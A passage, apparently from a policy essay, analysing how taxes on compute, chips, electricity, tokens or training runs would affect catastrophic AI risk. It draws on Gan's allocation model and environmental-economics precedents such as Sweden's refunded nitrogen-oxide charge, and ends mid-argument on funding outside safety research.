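The next table changes only this assumption in Gan's baseline. In the middle row, the half of learning that uses dedicated compute slows with the square root of the compute lost. In the bottom row, all learning slows this way.

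| What safety learning depends on | Speed of learning after the halving | Hazard at completion | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of compute and time (Gan) | 100% | −30% | 66% |
| Half of it on the amount | 85% | −7% | 75% |
| All of it on the amount | 71% | +23% | 83% |

The whole benefit depends on the first row. Halving compute leaves the risk of disaster unchanged if safety learning slows by about 15 percent, and raises it if learning slows more, even though the developer takes four months longer. So anyone who defends a compute tax because it delays development should be able to explain how safety researchers would keep at least 85 percent of their pace with half their chips.

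Gan tested safety technologies in which learning rises with total compute and found that his ranking of allocations hardly changed. But every allocation he compared used the same total. Whether learning depends on total compute matters little when deciding how to divide a fixed amount, as in his paper, but it matters a great deal when a tax reduces that amount.

The automated safety experiments described earlier used very few chips, which favors the top row for problems that are easy to measure. The lower rows become more realistic as AI agents do more of the safety research, or as that research comes to need long runs with the largest models.

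### Move compute from customers to safety research

A developer can also move chips from serving customers to safety research while keeping its total compute and capability research the same. Every capability then arrives on its original date, so any gain comes from the change in how compute is divided.

If the developer keeps the same shares throughout, raising safety research from 5 to 14.8 percent of compute and cutting the customer share from 45 to 35.2 percent lowers the chance of disaster from 75 to 57.7 percent. The chance falls further, to 51 percent, in the best schedule Gan found, where safety research starts with more than a third of all compute and is back at 5 percent by the halfway point on the capability scale. In the lower-risk case, that schedule reduces the chance from 25 to 14 percent.

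Starting early works because knowledge gained at the beginning reduces all the hazard that follows. It also takes little from customers, because they lose the most chips while the developer has fewer of them and the models are less useful. In both versions, customers lose 11.5 percent of the services they would have received over the 18 months, or roughly two months' worth.

Halving all compute reduces risk by 9 percentage points, compared with 24 for moving compute, and customers lose more value. In Gan's measure, the value of services is proportional to the square root of customer compute, so halving compute cuts the value customers get from a given model on a given date by 29 percent. Better models also arrive later.

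The comparison overstates the benefit of moved compute in a few ways. Gan assumes a regulator that can see what each chip is doing and enforce the shares. An ordinary tax would not cause such a shift, though mandatory compute shares might. The allocation model also has only one developer, and in Gan's racing model developers responded to a higher safety share by racing harder. Finally, the gain assumes that danger ends when AI outperforms the top experts. When Gan let the danger continue past that point, a constant division of compute with the same cost to customers left the chance of disaster at 99 percent.

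### Whether customers or capability research should pay

The extra safety compute could instead come from capability research. A chip taken from either source supports the same amount of safety research, but taking it from capability research also slows the developer and gives knowledge more time to build up. At the allocation Gan examines, where 14.8 percent already goes to safety, this removes 25 percent more hazard.

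Taking compute from capability research also makes customers wait. Each percentage point taken delays the research's completion by 0.11 months, or about three days, so customers get the best models later. They also wait longer for the chips that the research frees up when it ends. How much they lose depends on how many of those chips can serve them.

The tipping point, which Gan calls the funding threshold, comes when customers can use 63.5 percent of all compute after completion. Above that share, taking safety compute from customers now loses fewer services per unit of hazard removed than taking it from capability research, and below it the reverse is true. If customers could use 95 percent, each unit of lost services would remove 0.084 units of hazard when the compute comes from customers and 0.062 when it comes from capability research. If they could use only 45 percent, perhaps because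 data centers built for training suit customers badly, the figure for capability research would rise to 0.111, making it the better source.

The threshold depends on how the developer already uses its compute. When capability research takes more than about 64 percent of that compute, each point taken from it causes so little delay that taking it should be worthwhile even if customers could use every freed chip. Gan collects estimates both above and below 64 percent. OpenAI put about three quarters of its compute spending into research and development in 2024, and about half in 2025. Anthropic's share was about 60 percent in 2025. Its 2026 accounts give a higher figure, 73 percent, but that includes free users and internal work as well as research.

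How much customers value extra compute matters even more. Gan cites evidence that a 1% cut in the price of tokens raises demand by only slightly more than 1%. In his framework, this means that extra compute quickly loses value for customers who already have plenty, and that their losses soon become large if much of it is taken away. Taking compute from capability research would then sacrifice much less value than taking it from customers. The evidence covers only short-run responses, and customers may find more uses for cheap tokens over several years.

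A more ambitious safety program also strengthens the case for taking compute from capability research. Once the program takes away more than about 30 percent of customers' services, they have so little compute left that capability research should contribute, even if a finished developer could give customers 95 percent of its compute. Given the 2026 accounts and the evidence on tokens, capability research currently looks like the better source of compute for safety. But a developer under competitive pressure would rather cut its customers' compute, as Gan's racing developers do in a shortage.

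### Why a one-time price rise doesn't flatten the curve

Halving compute takes a very large tax, and even then compute keeps growing. Suppose a developer's compute doubles every six months and a permanent tax doubles the price. If the tax doesn't change how much the developer spends, the developer has half the compute it would otherwise have had on any given date. This puts it six months behind, but its compute still doubles every six months.

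In general, a price rise of b percent moves the curve by

delay = doubling time × log₂(1 + b/100)

This is longer than the delay in finishing, which is 4.1 months. A developer that did no research for six months and then followed its original path would finish in month 24 instead of month 18. With half its compute, the developer keeps working during those six months and finishes in month 22.1. If compute didn't grow, halving it would delay completion by 7.5 months.

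Taxes of a realistic size have much smaller effects. Ending the chip tariff's data center exemption could raise the price of compute by at most 17.5 percent. A rise of that size would move the curve by about six weeks and delay completion by about four weeks. Virginia's electricity tax would delay completion by about a day and a half if it covered all of a developer's compute.

Under the formula, the tax has to keep rising to lower the growth rate. To stretch the doubling time from six months to seven, the price would have to rise about 22 percent a year relative to its untaxed path. A constant tax could also slow growth if lower profits made investors less willing to finance new data centers, but the formula leaves out this effect because it holds budgets fixed.

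### Anthropic's six-week delay

One developer's decision shows how much a delay in one activity can differ from a delay in dangerous capabilities. On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and said that no incident had prompted the decision. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

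Lifland reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, the resulting median delay to dangerous capabilities is only two to three days, which the group considers a slight underestimate. The delay is short mainly because researchers can keep running experiments and improving existing models in the meantime, and the postponed run can start with whatever they have learned.

The same group expects more delay from a rule that makes a company wait before using each new model in its own research. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. Lifland estimates that if it lasted throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the group's model to estimate that a 14-day wait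 would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by about four months. Even the longer delay is modest because researchers carry on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. But a short wait that applies to every model adds up to more delay than a single six-week postponement.

A reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have finished a round of pretraining and moved on to later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Amodei's statement doesn't rule this out, and an outsider would need the company's compute records to check.

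*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical employees from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference to projects that include alignment. In Gan's scenario, two and a half extra days add about 0.007 units of safety knowledge. Speeding up safety learning by half a percent over 18 months would add slightly more, and 100 more people could probably do that. The postponement may still be worth more than the two or three extra days alone, because the next model will start training behind better security, which lowers the risk of the step itself.

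## Measure how closely the taxed input tracks the risk

In Gan's model, moving a tenth of a developer's compute from customers to safety research reduced the danger far more than halving all of its compute. A flat tax on compute gives developers no reason to make that shift, because it taxes every use at the same rate. How much this limitation matters depends on targeting, which is how closely the taxed quantity tracks the harm. Environmental economists have studied this problem since the 1960s, mostly for pollution that inspectors couldn't easily measure. Their main lesson is that a tax on something linked to harm works well only if the link is close and people who avoid the tax also avoid causing the harm.

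A tax can increase the harm it is meant to reduce if what it taxes is only loosely tied to that harm. In *Externalities and Corrective Taxes* (1966), Plott disputed the assumption, made by Pigou and many later economists, that a government should deal with a smoky factory by taxing its product. He argued that this is wrong except under restrictive conditions, because the harm comes from the smoke. Suppose a factory makes 1,000 units a week with a gas furnace and emits 20 tons of smoke. The gas furnace pays for itself only at high volume, so when a tax on the product cuts sales to 600 units, the owner goes back to an old coal furnace that emits 50 tons. Economists call coal an inferior input in this case because the factory uses more of it when it produces less.

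AI developers could face a similar choice. A system for monitoring AI agents costs about the same to design whether a developer runs a thousand agents or a million. A developer that shrinks might decide the system is no longer worth the cost, and run fewer agents with less supervision.

Sometimes a government can't tax a harmful activity but can tax something related to it, such as parking instead of driving. Green and Sheshinski (1976) and Sandmo (1978) compared direct taxes on a harmful good with indirect taxes on related goods. In the simplest case, a correctly set direct tax leaves nothing for the indirect ones to do. Without a direct tax, the best indirect rate is:

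indirect tax = harm per unit of the harmful activity × (fall in harmful activity / fall in taxed activity)

At the best tax rate, the last unit people give up was worth as much to them as the harm avoided by giving it up. Suppose an hour of dangerous chip time does $10 of expected harm and uses 1.5 kilowatt-hours. If developers save electricity only by cutting dangerous work, the best electricity tax is $6.67 per kilowatt-hour. If nine tenths of the savings come from better cooling and newer chips, the best tax is 67 cents. If developers save electricity by cutting safety research, harm rises as electricity use falls, so the government should subsidize electricity instead.

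### What a tax on output leaves out

A tax on pollution makes the product more expensive, so people buy less of it, and gives the producer a reason to pollute less per unit. A tax on the product has only the first effect. Fullerton, Hong and Metcalf's *A Tax on Output of the Polluting Industry Is Not a Tax on Pollution* (2001) calculates how much less a product tax achieves in a model economy with a clean good and a dirty one.

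Firms in the model make the dirty good from labor and emissions. Each unit of emissions costs a firm $1 and does 30 cents of damage to others. The best emissions tax is 24 cents, less than the damage, because the government already taxes wages, which makes further taxes more costly to the economy. Each unit of the dirty good uses half a unit of emissions, so the corresponding tax on the good is 12 percent. Fullerton and his co-authors found that a government that can't tax emissions should still charge this 12 percent, even though it doesn't target emissions directly.

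Starting from no environmental tax, a small tax on emissions raises welfare more than twice as much as a small tax on output. The gap widens quickly as firms become more able to replace emissions with labor, but it hardly depends on how readily consumers switch to the clean good.

For AI, the equivalent of polluting less per unit would be doing the same capability research with better testing, security or monitoring. A flat tax on compute rewards none of these, though they may be the cheapest ways to reduce the danger. The factor of two doesn't apply directly to AI, since Fullerton and colleagues picked plausible parameters for an imaginary industry. They also compared a tax on emissions with a tax on output, and note that a tax on an input would need a different model.

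Taxing an input works as well as taxing the harm itself when nobody can change how much harm each unit of the input causes. While removing carbon dioxide from a power station's exhaust was too expensive to be practical, a tax on the carbon in fuel was nearly a tax on emissions. But scrubbers can remove sulfur from smoke, so Sweden refunded its tax on the sulfur in fuel to firms that showed they had cut their emissions significantly. Sweden also charged large heat and power producers for their nitrogen oxide emissions. Producers without measuring equipment paid based on an assumed rate that was higher than typical emissions, which gave them a reason to install the equipment.

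The carbon in a fuel is usually a good measure of the carbon dioxide released by burning it. The sulfur in a fuel is a less reliable measure of sulfur dioxide emissions, because power plants can remove much of the gas with scrubbers. Compute is more like sulfur, since a developer can use an hour of chip time in ways that increase or reduce the danger.

### The obvious input can be the wrong one

Farm runoff resembles AI risk in that officials can't measure the harm at its source but can measure the inputs. *Second-Best Tax Policies to Reduce Nonpoint Source Pollution* (Larson, Helfand and House, 1996) examines lettuce growing in California's Salinas Valley, where nitrate from fertilizer leaches into the groundwater. Leaching depends on how much growers irrigate as well as how much fertilizer they apply, so a tax on nitrogen fertilizer directly targets only one of its causes.

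The researchers ran a crop simulator 756 times with different amounts of water and nitrogen. From the results, they estimated one formula for leaching and three alternative formulas for crop yield. They then calculated the cost of reducing leaching by 20 percent, from 114 to 91 kilograms per hectare. The cost is the combined loss to growers, suppliers and the government, before counting the benefit of cleaner water.

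| Yield formula | Best taxes on both inputs | Tax on water only | Tax on nitrogen only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | $8.74 per hectare | $8.90 | $25.85 |
| Square-root | $9.20 | $9.49 | $25.59 |
| Mitscherlich-Baule | $1.58 | $1.61 | $445.94 |

Taxing water alone costs only slightly more than taxing both inputs at the best rates, whereas taxing nitrogen alone costs at least 2.7 times as much as taxing water alone. (The $445.94 comes from a formula in which water and nitrogen can hardly replace each other.) This is because, in the leaching formula, using 1 percent less water at the starting point reduces leaching by about 1.5 percent, while using 1 percent less nitrogen reduces it by only 0.2 percent. With the square-root formula, growers reach the target by using 12 percent less water under a water tax or 42 percent less nitrogen under a nitrogen tax.

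The growers' tax bills would have been a poor guide to which tax to choose. The nitrogen tax would cost a grower less than the water tax ($79 per hectare compared with $138), but it wastes much more.

Farms also differ, so a single rate may be too high for some and too low for others. *Regulating nonpoint source pollution under heterogeneous conditions* (Helfand and House, 1995) examined lettuce on two soils in the same valley and concluded that uniform input taxes may cost little more than the most efficient policy. *Alternative Pollution Standards for Regulating Nonpoint-Source Pollution* (1995) found that restricting water there was almost as efficient as limiting the pollution itself. These studies all concern one crop in one valley. They show that taxing or limiting a well-chosen input can work almost as well as controlling the harm directly, but they don't show that such an input usually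 exists.

Taxing a badly chosen input can make things worse. Larson and colleagues warn that taxing one input can increase pollution if farmers replace it with another that also pollutes. The USDA Economic Research Service's *Economics of Water Quality Protection* (1999) notes that a herbicide tax may lead farmers to control weeds by turning the soil, causing more erosion. It also argues that governments should subsidize inputs that reduce pollution.

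For AI, the corresponding measure is how much the danger falls when developers use 1 percent less of an input. Gan's research elasticity of one half would put compute between nitrogen and water, but it describes the pace of research, not the danger. A developer that saves compute by skipping safety tests increases the danger, like the farmer who gives up herbicide and loses soil.

### Turn the link into a number

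*The Use of Regression Statistics to Analyze Imperfect Pricing Policies* (Jacobsen, Knittel and colleagues, 2020) shows how to score a tax base using R², a statistic most spreadsheets can calculate. An analyst plots the harm each product does against the quantity the government can tax, then fits a straight line, which gives the best available tax on each product. R² is the share of the variation in harm that the line accounts for, from 0 to 1. Under certain conditions, it also equals the share of the ideal tax's gain that the available tax achieves.

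If the tax on a product is wrong by e dollars, people buy too much or too little of it by an amount proportional to e. The average loss on each of those units is half of e, so the total loss is proportional to e². The best-fitting line has the smallest sum of squared errors, and therefore the smallest loss.

The result holds only if the harm per unit doesn't change with the tax and demand changes linearly with price. The errors in the tax must also be unrelated to how strongly demand for each product responds to its own price, and close substitutes must not tend to have similar or opposite errors.

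One of the paper's cases is American fuel-economy regulation, which in effect taxes cars according to the fuel they use per mile. A car's lifetime emissions also depend on how far it is driven before being scrapped, which varies widely between models. Regressing lifetime emissions on fuel use per mile gives an R² of 0.29, so the rules achieve less than a third of the gain from a policy that also counted lifetime mileage. Inaccurate fuel-economy tests do much less damage than leaving out mileage. A regression of newer, more accurate ratings on the old ones gives an R² above 0.97, so a regulator who corrects for the old test's overall bias loses very little.

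Jacobsen and colleagues measure the gains from a tax relative to a uniform tax set at the average harm, so the uniform tax scores zero even if it is much better than no tax.

To score a tax on AI, an official could list research projects, ask evaluators to rate how dangerous each one is, and calculate R², the share of the variation in the ratings that chip time or electricity explains. Random errors in the ratings make R² too low. If half the variation in the ratings is noise, a measured R² of 0.3 corresponds to a true value of 0.6. But some of the conditions for scoring a tax by R² are doubtful for AI. The harm from an hour of capability research depends on how much safety research developers have done, which the tax itself affects. Developers may also be able to replace one large, taxed training run with several small, untaxed ones that are just as dangerous. Because the tax is too high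 on the large run and too low on its close substitutes, R² would overstate how well the tax works.

### A worked example with three uses

Suppose an hour of chip time does $10 of harm in capability research, does $2 of harm in serving customers, and prevents $5 of harm in safety research, which counts as −$5 of harm. Suppose also that a tax of t dollars an hour reduces each use by b × t hours, with the same b for all three, and that developers don't move chips between uses.

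If an hour of some use does h dollars of harm, taxing that use avoids b × t × h of harm. The hours that users give up were worth between zero and t dollars each to them after paying for the chips, or t/2 on average. The net gain is therefore:

gain = b × (ht − t²/2)

The gain is largest when t equals h, where it is b × h²/2. If each use is taxed at its own h, the total gain is b × (100 + 4 + 25)/2, or 64.5b. This ideal scheme pays developers $5 for each hour of safety research.

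If all three uses pay the same rate, the gain is b × (7t − 3t²/2), where 7 is the sum of the harms. The best rate is about $2.33, and the gain is then 49b/6, only 13 percent of the ideal. If safety research is exempt, the gain is b × (12t − t²), which is largest at a rate of $6. If only capability research pays the tax, the best rate is $10.

| What the government taxes | Best rate per hour | Gain | Share of ideal | Share if a quarter of capability research passes as safety |
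|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each use at its own rate | $10, $2 and −$5 | 64.5b | 100% | 56% |
| Capability research only | $10 | 50b | 78% | 58% |
| Everything except safety research | $6 | 36b | 56% | 40% |
| Everything at one rate | $2.33 | 8.2b | 13% | 13% |

The uniform rate is easy to set too high. Above $4.67 an hour, the tax is worse than no tax. At $10, the correct rate for capability research, it loses 80b, more than the ideal scheme gains. Fullerton and colleagues could keep the rate on their blunt tax high because everything it covered did harm, but this tax also covers work that prevents harm.

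The last column shows what happens if developers relabel a quarter of their capability research as safety research. Relabeled hours escape the tax, so they contribute nothing to its gain. A tax on capability research alone still does better than a uniform tax until developers relabel about 84 percent of that research. A tax that exempts only safety research does better than a uniform one until they relabel about 75 percent. The ideal scheme loses more because it subsidizes the relabeled hours. If developers relabel more than 23 percent of capability research, the government does better without the subsidy and the customer tax. These limits assume that the relabeled fraction is fixed, but a higher tax would give developers more reason to relabel.

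The 13 percent figure depends heavily on assuming that the tax cuts each use by the same number of hours. Safety research uses much less compute than the other two uses, so it would probably give up fewer hours. If each use instead responds in proportion to its share of Gan's compute (50 for capability research, 5 for safety research and 45 for customers), the uniform tax achieves 60 percent of the ideal gain. Exempting safety research raises this to 69 percent, and taxing capability research alone raises it to 94 percent. The uniform tax does fairly well here because there is little safety research for it to discourage.

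But each hour of such a small program might prevent $50 of harm instead of $5. The uniform tax would then achieve only 7 percent of the possible gain, and even a tax on capability research alone would achieve only 28 percent, because most of the gain comes from expanding safety research. A designer therefore needs at least a rough estimate of how much harm an extra hour of safety compute prevents before settling for a uniform tax.

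### Compare chips, chip time, training runs, electricity and tokens

The amount of computation is a poor indicator of whether the work is dangerous. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) estimates that training a leading model takes close to 10²⁷ operations, and that answering OpenAI's users takes about as many in a year. The paper is about making AI cheaper and greener, not safer, but its estimates imply that a flat tax on operations would charge about as much for a year of mostly harmless answers as for the training run that produced a more dangerous model.

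In the example with equal responses, the best rate for a tax on tokens sold is $2 an hour, which achieves 3 percent of the ideal gain. The tax may also free chips for capability research. Each hour taken from customers avoids $2 of harm, but each hour added to capability research causes $10. If more than a fifth of the freed time goes to capability research, the tax increases total harm, much as the product tax did in the smoky factory example.

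Electricity is easy to tax because utilities already meter it, but Faivre and Cen point out that AI is hard to separate from other computing. They ask whether electricity for a search engine counts as AI-related if the searches later provide training data. The amount of AI work per kilowatt-hour also changes quickly. Bornstein and Bedi report that Google has cut its emissions per prompt more than thirtyfold. Developers can therefore use newer chips and better software to do the same dangerous research while paying less electricity tax.

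A tax on chips tracks the risk more closely than a tax on electricity, because better cooling doesn't change the amount owed. But a tax at purchase doesn't depend on how heavily the owner uses the chip. The equipment in Epoch AI's model data center runs at 71 percent of capacity, and raising that to 85 percent would yield a fifth more work with no additional chip tax. A tax on chip time, adjusted for each chip's speed, would apply to the extra work.

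It also matters whose compute the government taxes. Leading developers probably account for less than half of the world's compute. If the rest is harmless and responds to the tax in the same way, taxing it too cuts the 60 percent in the version with Gan's division to 30 percent or less.

Taxing large training runs leaves out customers and most small firms. How closely such a tax tracks the risk of catastrophe depends on how much of the danger comes from final training runs rather than experiments. In 2024 OpenAI used about nine times as much compute for experiments as for final runs. If both are equally dangerous per hour, a tax on final runs reaches 5 of the 50 units in Gan's division and achieves 9 percent of the ideal gain. If all the danger of capability research comes from the final runs, the same tax achieves 99 percent.

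The AI Futures Project expects Anthropic's postponed run to cause a delay of only two to three days, which is evidence against that second possibility. A tax that led developers to postpone or shrink their largest runs could have a similarly small effect.

### Where the amount of compute misses the danger

Any tax based on the amount of compute tracks risk poorly for small specialized models. The American executive order on AI from October 2023, since revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations for most models but only 10²³ for those trained mainly on biological sequence data. Its drafters evidently thought a biological model could deserve attention with a thousandth of the training compute, but under a flat tax on operations, the developer of such a model would pay only a thousandth as much. Removing the safeguards from an open model takes an even smaller fraction of the compute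 used to train it, and can make the model considerably more dangerous.

The type of computation tracks risk no better than the amount does. AI systems that do research run on inference. Reinforcement learning also uses inference, because a model has to produce many answers before its developer can train it on the good ones. On the chips, both look much like serving customers, so a tax that exempted all inference as harmless would miss some of the research that speeds up AI most.

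The table ranks the tax bases by how closely they track catastrophic risk, starting with the closest.

| Tax base | Harmless or protective work it charges | Dangerous work it misses | How a developer can pay less without reducing the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip time for capability research, including experiments and AI researchers | Little | Research under another label | Relabel it |
| All chip time at leading developers | Customers and safety research | Small specialized models elsewhere | Use more efficient algorithms |
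| Chips | The same, plus most other AI computing | Work on chips bought before the tax | Run each chip for more hours |
| Large training runs | Some safety research | Experiments, AI researchers and smaller runs | Stay below the threshold |
| Electricity | Nearly all computing, plus cooling | Little in the taxed area | Improve cooling and buy newer chips |
| Tokens sold | Mostly harmless customer use | All internal research | Move chips from customers to research |

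This ranking is a judgment, since no one appears to have run the regression for AI. The rank of training runs is the least certain. They would move up to second if evaluators found that danger appears mainly when developers scale up a finished method, and down to fifth if experiments and AI researchers came to account for nearly all progress.

A tax on the closest base requires officials to know what each chip is doing, which they can't learn from a sales invoice or an electricity meter. They would need the developer's own records of its jobs and someone to check how those jobs are labeled. If they can't get those, the best fallback is to tax all chip time at the leading developers, at a rate well below the estimated harm from capability research. In the version with Gan's division, the best uniform rate is $5.65 an hour, compared with $10 for capability research alone, and it drops to $3.40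 if each hour of safety research prevents $50 of harm.

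## Design the tax so that it moves effort to safety

A designer who wants to improve on a flat compute tax has to decide what to tax, which work gets relief, where the money goes and who checks the claims. Developers can respond to each choice by changing their paperwork instead of their research, so the designer should also decide in advance what evidence would show that the tax has failed.

### Choose what to tax

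A tax on research compute matches the danger more closely than a tax on all compute, but officials have to be able to tell compute used for research from compute used to serve customers. The tax also covers safety research unless the law exempts that research.

Rates that rise with the amount used can narrow the tax further. Gan's reference developer uses 55 units of compute for research. If the government charged nothing on the first 40, 10 percent of the price on the next 10 and 40 percent above that, the developer would owe tax equal to the price of three units. Its average rate would be only 5.5 percent, but the 40 percent rate is the one that matters when it decides whether to drop one of its last five units.

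*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, a June 2026 post by the blogger felipecalerof, proposes a tax like this as one layer of a larger scheme. Each company would have a yearly cap on its research compute, with a progressive tax just below the cap that starts high enough to exempt small companies. A separate limit on single training runs would stop a company from using its whole allowance on one giant model. It would also catch some cheating, because a large training run is hard to pass off as customer service. Companies with an approved safety case, a documented argument that they can manage faster progress, would get a higher cap. The caps are meant for dangers that might appear suddenly at some level of capability, and the tax is meant for harms that grow gradually.

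The scheme depends on a workable definition of research. felipecalerof would include all compute and outside AI services that a company controls and whose output helps its research, and would also count the operations in failed runs. Officials could roughly check the figure for research compute by subtracting customer inference from the total compute the company owns, although a dishonest company would inflate the customer figure. Companies might also split up to get several allowances, so the law would have to add up the compute of related firms. Limits that affect only the leaders let followers catch up, which can make a disaster more likely in some racing models.

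The tax also has to last long enough. While it holds research back, chips and published methods keep improving, so a company can make a bigger jump when the tax ends than it could have made when it began. felipecalerof calls this stored-up progress an overhang and argues that a six-month pause now might gain no time later, when models are more dangerous and safety research is more productive. A tax creates less overhang than a pause because companies will pay more to continue as research becomes more rewarding, but this also means that a constant rate slows them less each year.

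If the tax base is failing, reported research compute will drop while total compute and the pace of model improvement continue on trend. A cluster of companies just below the threshold would be another warning sign.

### Give relief to safety work

An exemption or a credit lowers the price of safety compute relative to capability compute. A 20 percent tax with a full exemption for safety research lowers that relative price by 17 percent, while a 25 percent credit on safety spending, with no tax, lowers it by 25 percent. The exemption would need a 33 percent tax to match the credit, and unlike the credit, that tax would also make capability research more expensive.

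AI Frontiers' *Catalytic Regulation* recommends tax credits and government purchasing partly because they don't impose compliance costs or slow development. Someone who wants to slow capability research would need additional measures.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), an advocacy group, proposes a 25 percent tax credit for research on AI security and responsible development. To qualify, a company would have to spend more on this research than in the previous year and publish its findings, according to Axios' *Tech advocates push AI tax incentive in reconciliation* (2025).

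The effect depends on whether the credit covers all of a company's qualifying spending or only the increase over last year. If it covers only the increase, an extra dollar this year earns 25 cents but raises next year's baseline by a dollar, which reduces next year's credit by 25 cents. With an 8 percent discount rate, the net reward is less than 2 cents. If the credit covers all spending once the total exceeds last year's, a fast-growing company can collect it for increases it would have made anyway. Developers without taxable profits, as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have been, would get little from an income tax credit unless the government paid it in cash or let them deduct it from a compute tax.

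Eyal and Arbel combine a credit for safety research with three other measures. Consumers would get a credit for buying AI products certified as safe, much as some governments reward people for buying efficient appliances. Developers that broke safety requirements would face escalating tax penalties, and the revenue would fund public research on AI safety. In *Racing to Safety*, a 2026 follow-up article, Eyal-Cohen and Arbel stress that this approach can make safety research profitable without making capability research unprofitable. They think that suits a government determined to win a race with China.

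The penalties come closest in this package to a tax on danger, because a developer can avoid them by becoming safer. The consumer credit is less promising for preventing a catastrophe. A certificate can cover what buyers notice, such as reliability and data protection, but a company's most dangerous model may be one it hasn't released.

### Sweden's refunded pollution charge

Sweden's charge on nitrogen oxides is high, but it takes little money from polluters as a group. Since the charge began in 1992, the government has kept a small part of the revenue for administration and returned the rest to the large combustion plants that pay the charge, in proportion to the useful energy they produce.

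In 2024, Swedish plants paid 50 kronor per kilogram of nitrogen oxides they emitted and got back 8.61 kronor per megawatt-hour they produced, according to the Swedish Environmental Protection Agency's *Kväveoxidavgiften* (2025). At those rates, a plant that produces 100,000 megawatt-hours and emits 0.1 kilograms per megawatt-hour pays 500,000 kronor and gets back 861,000. A plant that produces the same amount but emits 0.3 kilograms per megawatt-hour pays 1.5 million kronor and also gets back 861,000. Plants get back more than they pay if they emit less than about 0.17 kilograms per megawatt-hour.

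A plant that emits one more kilogram pays the charge but gets a small part of it back through its own refund. Sterner and Höglund (2000), in *Output-Based Refunding of Emission Payments*, derive the remaining incentive:

incentive to cut emissions = charge × (1 − the plant's share of total output)

With many small plants, this is almost the full charge. *Refunded emission payments theory, distribution of costs, and Swedish experience* (Sterner and Höglund-Isaksson, 2006) likewise concludes that a refunded charge provokes less resistance than a tax and, if there are many producers, encourages about as much cleanup. The refund also removes most of the reason to produce less, since each extra megawatt-hour earns money.

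*Innovation Effects of the Swedish NOx Charge* (Höglund-Isaksson and Sterner, 2009) reports that plants in the scheme halved their emissions per unit of energy between 1992 and 2007, while their energy production rose 77 percent. About a third of the early reductions cost almost nothing, because plants had to measure their emissions continuously and learned from this how to adjust their burners. Sweden also had emission limits for each plant, but its environmental agency estimated that these alone would have achieved only about a third of the reduction.

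Total emissions from the plants covered stayed at about 15,000 tons a year over the same period, partly because the government had extended the charge to smaller plants, roughly doubling the number covered. Still, a refund that protects output doesn't guarantee a lower total. In the AI equivalent, developers' safety share would rise, but they would keep growing and the danger wouldn't fall. The Swedish Environmental Protection Agency also finds that emissions per unit have hardly fallen since the 2010s.

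The refund probably did more to make the charge politically possible than to protect output. Sterner and Höglund calculate that an ordinary tax at the same rate would have reduced output by only 2 or 3 percent, but they doubt that Sweden could have passed one. When the environmental agency later proposed replacing the charge with an ordinary tax, Skogsindustrierna and Energiföretagen Sverige (2023), the associations of forest and energy companies, objected, saying the refund had helped make such a high charge possible.

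### Find a matching refund for AI

Sweden charged for the harm itself, which meters in the plants could measure. If a government instead charged for compute and returned the money in proportion to tokens sold, developers would gain by serving more customers with each chip, whether or not they made their models safer. If the charge covered only research compute, companies that sell a lot and do little research would gain. This would slow capability research and shield customers from the charge, but the charge would also apply to safety research.

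The refund rewards safety only if it depends on safety work. Norway's fund for nitrogen oxides similarly pays companies according to what they spend on reducing emissions. Suppose three developers each use 50 units of compute for capability research and 5 for safety research, and the government taxes compute for capability research at 10 percent of its price. The tax raises enough to buy 15 units of compute, which is the total the three developers use for safety. A refund in proportion to safety compute would therefore at first cover the whole cost of that compute.

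The reward for one more hour of safety research is lower, because the extra hour reduces the refund on each of the developer's existing hours. The reward starts at two thirds of the hour's price and falls to one third if all three developers double their safety research. A small charge can finance such a large reward because capability research uses ten times as much compute as safety research.

Developers would be tempted to cheat. With the same numbers, a developer that relabeled an hour of capability research as safety research would gain 73 percent of the hour's price, mostly from the refund. Norway can check whether a company has bought a filter more easily than anyone can identify safety research.

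Another difference from Sweden is that AI has only a few leading developers, whereas no owner in Sweden has ever produced more than 12 percent of the energy in a year. If there were three equal developers, each would get back a third of any extra charge it paid, so a 10 percent charge would discourage capability research only as much as a 6.7 percent tax with no refund.

A refund based on results would be closer to the Swedish one. An auditor could test each developer's models for dangerous behavior, and the government could divide the pool by how much service each developer provides to customers, weighted by its test scores. Developers would then choose the cheapest way to improve their scores, whether through research, monitoring or withholding a model. The scheme's weakness is that tests are best at finding failures that are already easy to measure. If scores improve much faster on the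 auditor's usual tests than on new ones, developers are probably training their models to pass the usual tests.

### Spend the revenue on safety research

A government can also keep the revenue and fund safety research directly. Jones (2025) ends *Reducing A.I.'s Existential Risk* by asking whether governments should do this with a tax on GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing.

His model compares the consumption people would give up with the deaths that spending might prevent. In the baseline, AI poses a 1 percent risk of extinction, the danger is ten years away, and spending can remove at most half of the risk. With each life valued at $10 million, the best amount to spend on reducing the risk is 15.8 percent of GDP a year. Across 10 million simulations with other assumptions, the best amount averages 8.1 percent, but it is zero in a third of them.

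Approximately, spending is worthwhile if

ξ × T × W > 1

Here ξ is the fraction of the removable risk that one year's GDP would eliminate, T is the number of years available, and W is what people would pay to remove that risk, as a multiple of GDP per person. The baseline gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3. If spending were a fifth as effective, the result would be 0.6 and the best amount to spend would be zero. The case for a safety fund therefore depends on how well researchers can use the money as well as how dangerous AI is.

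Gilson (2026) reports Jones's view that the United States should spend at least 1 percent of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year, on AI safety research. The largest cloud companies are spending roughly $700 billion on data centers in 2026, so a 10 percent tax on that spending would raise at most $70 billion, less than a quarter of what Jones recommends. His calculation supports the research spending more than it supports the tax, since income taxes or borrowing could fund the same research.

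How much the spending adds depends on what developers do with their own safety programs. Suppose a levy takes 10 of a developer's 100 units of compute and the government gives all 10 to outside safety researchers.

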